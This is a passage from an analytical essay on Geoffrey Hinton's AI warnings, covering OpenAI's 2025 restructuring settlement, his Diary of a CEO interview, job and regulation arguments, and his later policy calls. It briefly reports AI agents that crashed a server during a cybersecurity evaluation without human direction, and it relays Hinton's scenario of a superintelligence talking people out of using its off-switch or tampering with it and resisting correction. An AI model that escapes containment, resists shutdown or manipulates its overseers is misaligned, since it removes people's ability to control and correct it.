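Hinton did sign the next letter. On 4 August, more than 100 people and organisations used it to put seven questions to OpenAI itself, according to Encode (2025). They asked, for example, whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put its mission first and what would happen to the profit cap. They also called for "at least a basic level of transparency" (quoted in Futurism). This was a more modest demand than in April, when Hinton wanted the attorneys general to halt the restructuring.

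### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board.

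Of the six safeguards, the independent majority and the promise to help a rival were best preserved. The promise is in OpenAI's charter, which the PBC must publish, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concluded that it is not legally binding. The priority of the mission and the attorneys general's power to enforce it survive mainly for safety decisions and do not cover matters such as lobbying.

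The profit cap and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI are gone. In place of the cap, the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many extra shares the nonprofit would get, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public gained or lost. The organisers also worried that the 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better.

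They judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. His doubt is reasonable, since at the time of the settlement every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board.

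It is uncertain how much the April letter contributed to OpenAI's change of plan in May. Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI credited its talks with both offices and with civic leaders. Neither account mentions the letter. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk.

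The letter reached the attorneys general 18 days before OpenAI changed course. It pressed for what OpenAI then conceded, but so did others. The request closest to the final terms came in the May letter, which asked for the PBC's certificate to put the mission first. The October terms grant this on matters of safety and security. Hinton contributed mainly publicity, since the coverage featured his name prominently.

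### How the conditions have worked in 2026

Kolter partly answered Weissman in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. He said that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also said nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

The break-in at Hugging Face that July was a harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review the organisers published in September, draws on OpenAI's own account. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The organisers could not establish whether anyone had told Kolter's committee about the earlier warning signs. They rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant"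 with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The incident alone does not prove a breach, because people who care only about safety can also misjudge a risk. But it does show that the power to halt a release is of limited use against danger from a model still in testing, unless the committee hears about problems in time.

The review found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had not done so, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards.

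OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the organisers want it to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers after the sale. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit controls the PBC only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board may decide to give up.

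## The Diary of a CEO interview, June 2025

On 16 June 2025 Steven Bartlett published a long interview with Hinton that covers nearly all his worries about AI and is the fullest statement of his views from these months. The episode's title attributes to him the words "We've Already Lost Control", but in the interview itself, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called himself agnostic about how things would turn out. He said that when he feels slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast", and when he is cheerful he thinks someone will figure out a way to stay safe.

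Hinton distinguished the risk of people misusing AI, which he said accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short term risks", from the risk of AI becoming so intelligent that it decides it doesn't need people. These risks overlap. Hinton said that a superintelligence wanting to get rid of people would probably use an engineered virus, which is also on his misuse list. The Hugging Face break-in a year later was a cyberattack that no person had ordered. Better defences against viruses and hackers would therefore be useful whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

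### The misuse list

Hinton put cyberattacks first, saying they had increased "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%" between 2023 and 2024, probably because language models make it easier to trick people into giving away their login details (phishing). He had given the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ the same figure for cybercrime in May (*The good, the bad, and the apocalypse*, 2025).

The figure is almost certainly wrong for cyberattacks as a whole. It probably comes from an October 2023 report by the security firm SlashNext, which counted 1,265% more malicious phishing emails than in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The report covers only one kind of attack and an earlier period, and SlashNext sells protection against phishing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and 860,000 in 2024, although reported losses rose by a third, to more than $16 billion.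 Many victims never complain, but a twelvefold rise in attacks would almost certainly have increased the number of complaints.

Hinton said that AI can already search 100 million lines of code for known weaknesses, and that some well-informed people expect it to invent new kinds of cyberattack by 2030. He has spread his family's money across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brings one down.

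Hinton worried that "one crazy guy with a grudge", or a small cult with a few million dollars, could engineer a dangerous virus. He was less worried about governments, which have to fear retaliation and the virus spreading back to their own people. He said that someone without much skill in molecular biology could already create new viruses with AI. This claim went beyond the public evidence. Three months later, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced the first working viruses with AI-written genomes, but making them had required specialists, and the viruses infected only bacteria.

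Hinton argued that someone who wanted to corrupt an election would collect as much data as possible about every voter and have an AI write messages that each would find convincing, for example telling them not to vote. He suspected that this was part of the reason Elon Musk's team was gathering US government data, though he had "no reason other than common sense" to think so. By July, in the One Decision podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he thought it was the main reason, though he still called this speculation and offered no new evidence. The method may work less well than he assumes. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in 2024 that political messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but that tailoring them to the individual reader made no measurable difference.

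Hinton blamed echo chambers on the profit motive. YouTube and Facebook earn more when people click, and people click on what makes them indignant, so the companies show them more and more extreme things. He noticed the effect in his own news feed, where three quarters of the stories were about AI, so he couldn't tell whether the whole world was talking about it.

Hinton argues that autonomous weapons, even if they work as intended, would lead powerful countries to invade weak ones more often. An invading country's dead soldiers come home in bags and their families protest, but dead robots would cause less protest. He thinks these weapons are coming whatever anyone does, and told One Decision that his one hope was a ban after people had seen them used, as happened with chemical weapons after the First World War. The war in Ukraine complicates his argument, since cheap drones have also helped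 a smaller country hold off a larger one.

Hinton complained that the European Union's AI regulations contain a clause exempting all military uses. The exemption in the EU's AI Act is narrower than that. It covers only systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells the same system to hospitals still has to comply. Hinton concluded that governments are willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves. That is only partly fair, because the Act restricts how police use live facial recognition in public places, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

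### Making AI not want to take over

Hinton doesn't believe anyone could stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people. He thinks it would have so many ways to do it that there is no point in speculating about them. He said anyone curious about life as the less intelligent species should "ask a chicken".

In July, the hosts of One Decision asked Hinton why people couldn't just turn a superintelligence off. He said it could persuade whoever was in charge of the switch that using it would be a terrible mistake. By then it might also be allocating work to data centres, and could interfere with the switch. He argued that because people cannot take away its ability to harm them, research has to make sure it never wants to.

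Hinton admitted that nobody knows how to make a neural network benevolent. Programmers cannot write benevolence into it line by line, because the network learns from data. He compared their influence to a parent's. Rewards and punishments help, he said, but setting a good example matters most, and companies train chatbots on everything they can find on the web, "including the diaries of serial killers".

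This reasoning is persuasive about a machine far more intelligent than people. It applies less to the years before one exists, when people can still limit what AI systems have access to and watch what they do. Nobody knows how long that period will last. Hinton guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, though he thought it might come sooner and that 50 years was still possible.

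In January Hinton had asked Andrew Marr how many examples he knew of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He gave Bartlett an example himself, saying that mothers are smarter than babies, "but babies are in control", because evolution has made mothers unable to bear the sound of their crying. When Bartlett objected that this isn't true of all mothers, Hinton agreed and said that bad things happen in those cases.

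The comparison has other problems. A baby can influence its mother because she cares about it, for example by making her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Evolution produced that care because babies carry their mothers' genes, and an AI has no similar connection to people. Mothers also care mostly about their own children, whereas a superintelligence would have to care about everyone.

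Hinton nevertheless based a proposal on the comparison. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August, he said that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts", according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025). He argued that most such AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, "because they don't want us to die". Zhao (2025) reports that by December he was applying this argument even to an AI that could rewrite its own code, since most human mothers would not switch off their instincts to make life easier. He expected technology company leaders to dislike the idea because they assume that people must stay in charge.

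The point about rewriting is the best part of the proposal. An AI deciding whether to change its goals will judge the change by its current goals, so one that cares about people has a reason to keep caring. By the same logic, a badly designed AI will resist correction, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the AI became powerful, and Hinton has not explained how they could do that.

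The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who also spoke at Ai4, told CNN that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and thinks nobody should be asked to give those up. Whether this answers Hinton depends on whether people could control a superintelligence. If they could, they would have no need to accept the humiliation of being its babies. But Hinton believes they couldn't, which leaves a choice between an AI that cares about them and one that doesn't. Yann LeCun took the proposal as a simplified version of his own plan, which is to build AI that can only pursue objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. But LeCun's plan, unlike Hinton's, would leave people giving the orders.

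Hinton had told Bartlett a less flattering version of the same story. In the good scenario, a dumb chief executive, probably the son of the previous one, has a brilliant assistant who makes all his ideas work, and he feels great because he doesn't understand that he isn't really in control. In the bad scenario, the assistant thinks, "why do we need him?"

### Jobs

When Bartlett asked what the biggest threat to human happiness was, Hinton named joblessness. He called huge job displacement "definitely more probable than not" and believed it had already begun, citing an article in *The Atlantic* about graduates struggling to find work.

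Hinton thinks AI will replace what he calls "mundane intellectual labor", just as the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle and ended digging ditches as a job. People usually reply that new technology creates new jobs, and give the example of cash machines, which did not put most bank tellers out of work. Hinton thinks the Industrial Revolution is a better comparison because, if AI can do all mundane intellectual labor, it will also do any new jobs of that kind.

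His main example was his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans it into a chatbot, checks the reply and is done in five, so the service needs only a fifth as many people to answer the same number of letters. If faster work led to five times as many letters, nobody would lose a job, but people don't complain more just because replies are quicker to write. Hinton made an exception for healthcare, where patients would happily use five times as much of a doctor's time. He thought most jobs were more like his niece's.

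His argument depends on that last step, but he gave no evidence for it. The history of cash machines is a reason not to assume it. The economist James Bessen found that the machines cut the number of tellers each American branch needed, but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Few people would have predicted that demand for branches could grow so much.

Hinton told Bartlett that if he worked in a call centre he would be "terrified". Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less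 pay. The decline supports Hinton's view of the direction of change, but a fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is much smaller than the 80% in his niece's example.

Evidence about young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI was not the only cause. Hinton was probably right that some graduates were already feeling the effects. The huge displacement he expects had not happened by late 2026, but he gave no date for it, so he could still be right.

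He repeated the forecast on Bloomberg TV in October 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reports his argument that AI companies will not earn back what they are spending unless AI replaces workers.

Hinton advised training as a plumber, because it will be a long time before AI is as good as people at physical work. (The advice to follow one's heart comes from a clip of Musk, though The Singju Post's transcript prints it under Hinton's name.) He had no real answer for everyone else. A universal basic income would stop people starving, but many would still lose the dignity they get from working. He also expected the gap between rich and poor to grow, since the gains would go to the companies that sell or use AI.

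### The case for regulation

When Bartlett asked what he would tell world leaders, Hinton answered "highly regulated capitalism". He thinks capitalism has worked well, but governments need rules that let companies profit only by doing things that are good for people. Google's search engine met that test without regulation, he said, while YouTube needs regulation because it profits from showing people extreme things. On AI, he repeated his requests from April that governments make companies spend on safety and that the public press governments to do so. He thought ordinary people could do little else.

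American companies argued that regulation would help China. Hinton accepted that it might, but asked whether the United States wanted to compete by doing "a lot of harm" to its own society. He also conceded to One Decision that regulation slows innovation. In a passage quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, however, he called the companies' claim that regulation would be a brake on progress "nonsense" and said that "regulation is the steering wheel". The two answers are hard to reconcile, and the concession is more convincing, because a safety test that delays a release does slow a company down. The argument for the test is that its benefits justify the delay.

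Hinton told Bartlett that companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits", which overstates American law. Directors have duties to the company and its shareholders, but courts give them wide freedom to decide what serves those interests. A board that devoted a third of its compute to safety could easily defend the decision as protecting the company's future. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court said that the law does not require companies to put profit above everything else. Courts rule against directors mainly when they openly disregard shareholders, as Craigslist's directors did in a case that eBay won in Delaware in 2010. Hinton's claim is even less accurate for Anthropic and, since October 2025, OpenAI, because they are public benefit corporations.

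Most of the pressure Hinton describes comes from investors and competitors. His case for regulation still holds, because a company that is free to put safety first can lose business to one that doesn't.

Hinton said that we really need "a kind of world government that works", run by thoughtful people, but he saw no sign of one. He didn't think that AI development would slow down either. He blamed competition, as he had in 2023, and added that AI is too useful to stop and that armies want it. He told One Decision that a treaty like those on nuclear weapons was impossible because no country would let others inspect its servers. But he hoped that rivals would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war.

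### What he has asked for since

On 22 October 2025 Hinton signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, organised the statement. Three months earlier he had told One Decision that there was no chance of stopping AI development. The two positions are compatible, because the statement would allow AI for medicine or education to continue, and AI's usefulness was one of his reasons for thinking that nobody would stop it. His other main reason, competition between countries, applies equally to superintelligence.

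On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a private briefing for US senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Fourlis (2026), writing in Greek in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that Hinton warned afterwards that there was "a year, maybe" left to set limits. According to the article's AI-generated summary, Hinton also proposed a law requiring off-switches in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected that it might harm innovation. In 2025 Hinton had explained why an off-switch would fail against a superintelligence. Presumably he would want one because it could still work on the weaker systems that exist now.

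A week after the briefing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban resembles the one proposed in the statement Hinton had signed.

On 13 October he, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists then made a narrower request, for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures. Constantin also quotes him as saying people have only "a couple of years to adapt". Countries could agree to such a body much more easily than to a ban, since none of them benefits when an AI system escapes its developer's control. But the body would face the problem Hinton had raised in July 2025, that countries don't want outsiders looking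 at their servers.

By November he wanted AI development to slow down. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an account of his interview with Channel 4 News, places him firmly in the "slow it down, fast" camp. He was glad that Anthropic warned people about the dangers, but was not convinced by its argument that it should carry on in case China got there first. He saw a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate people, and said that far too little effort was going into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence. In June 2025 he had dismissed a slowdown as something competition would never allow. By the time he spoke to Channel 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one, with backing from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.
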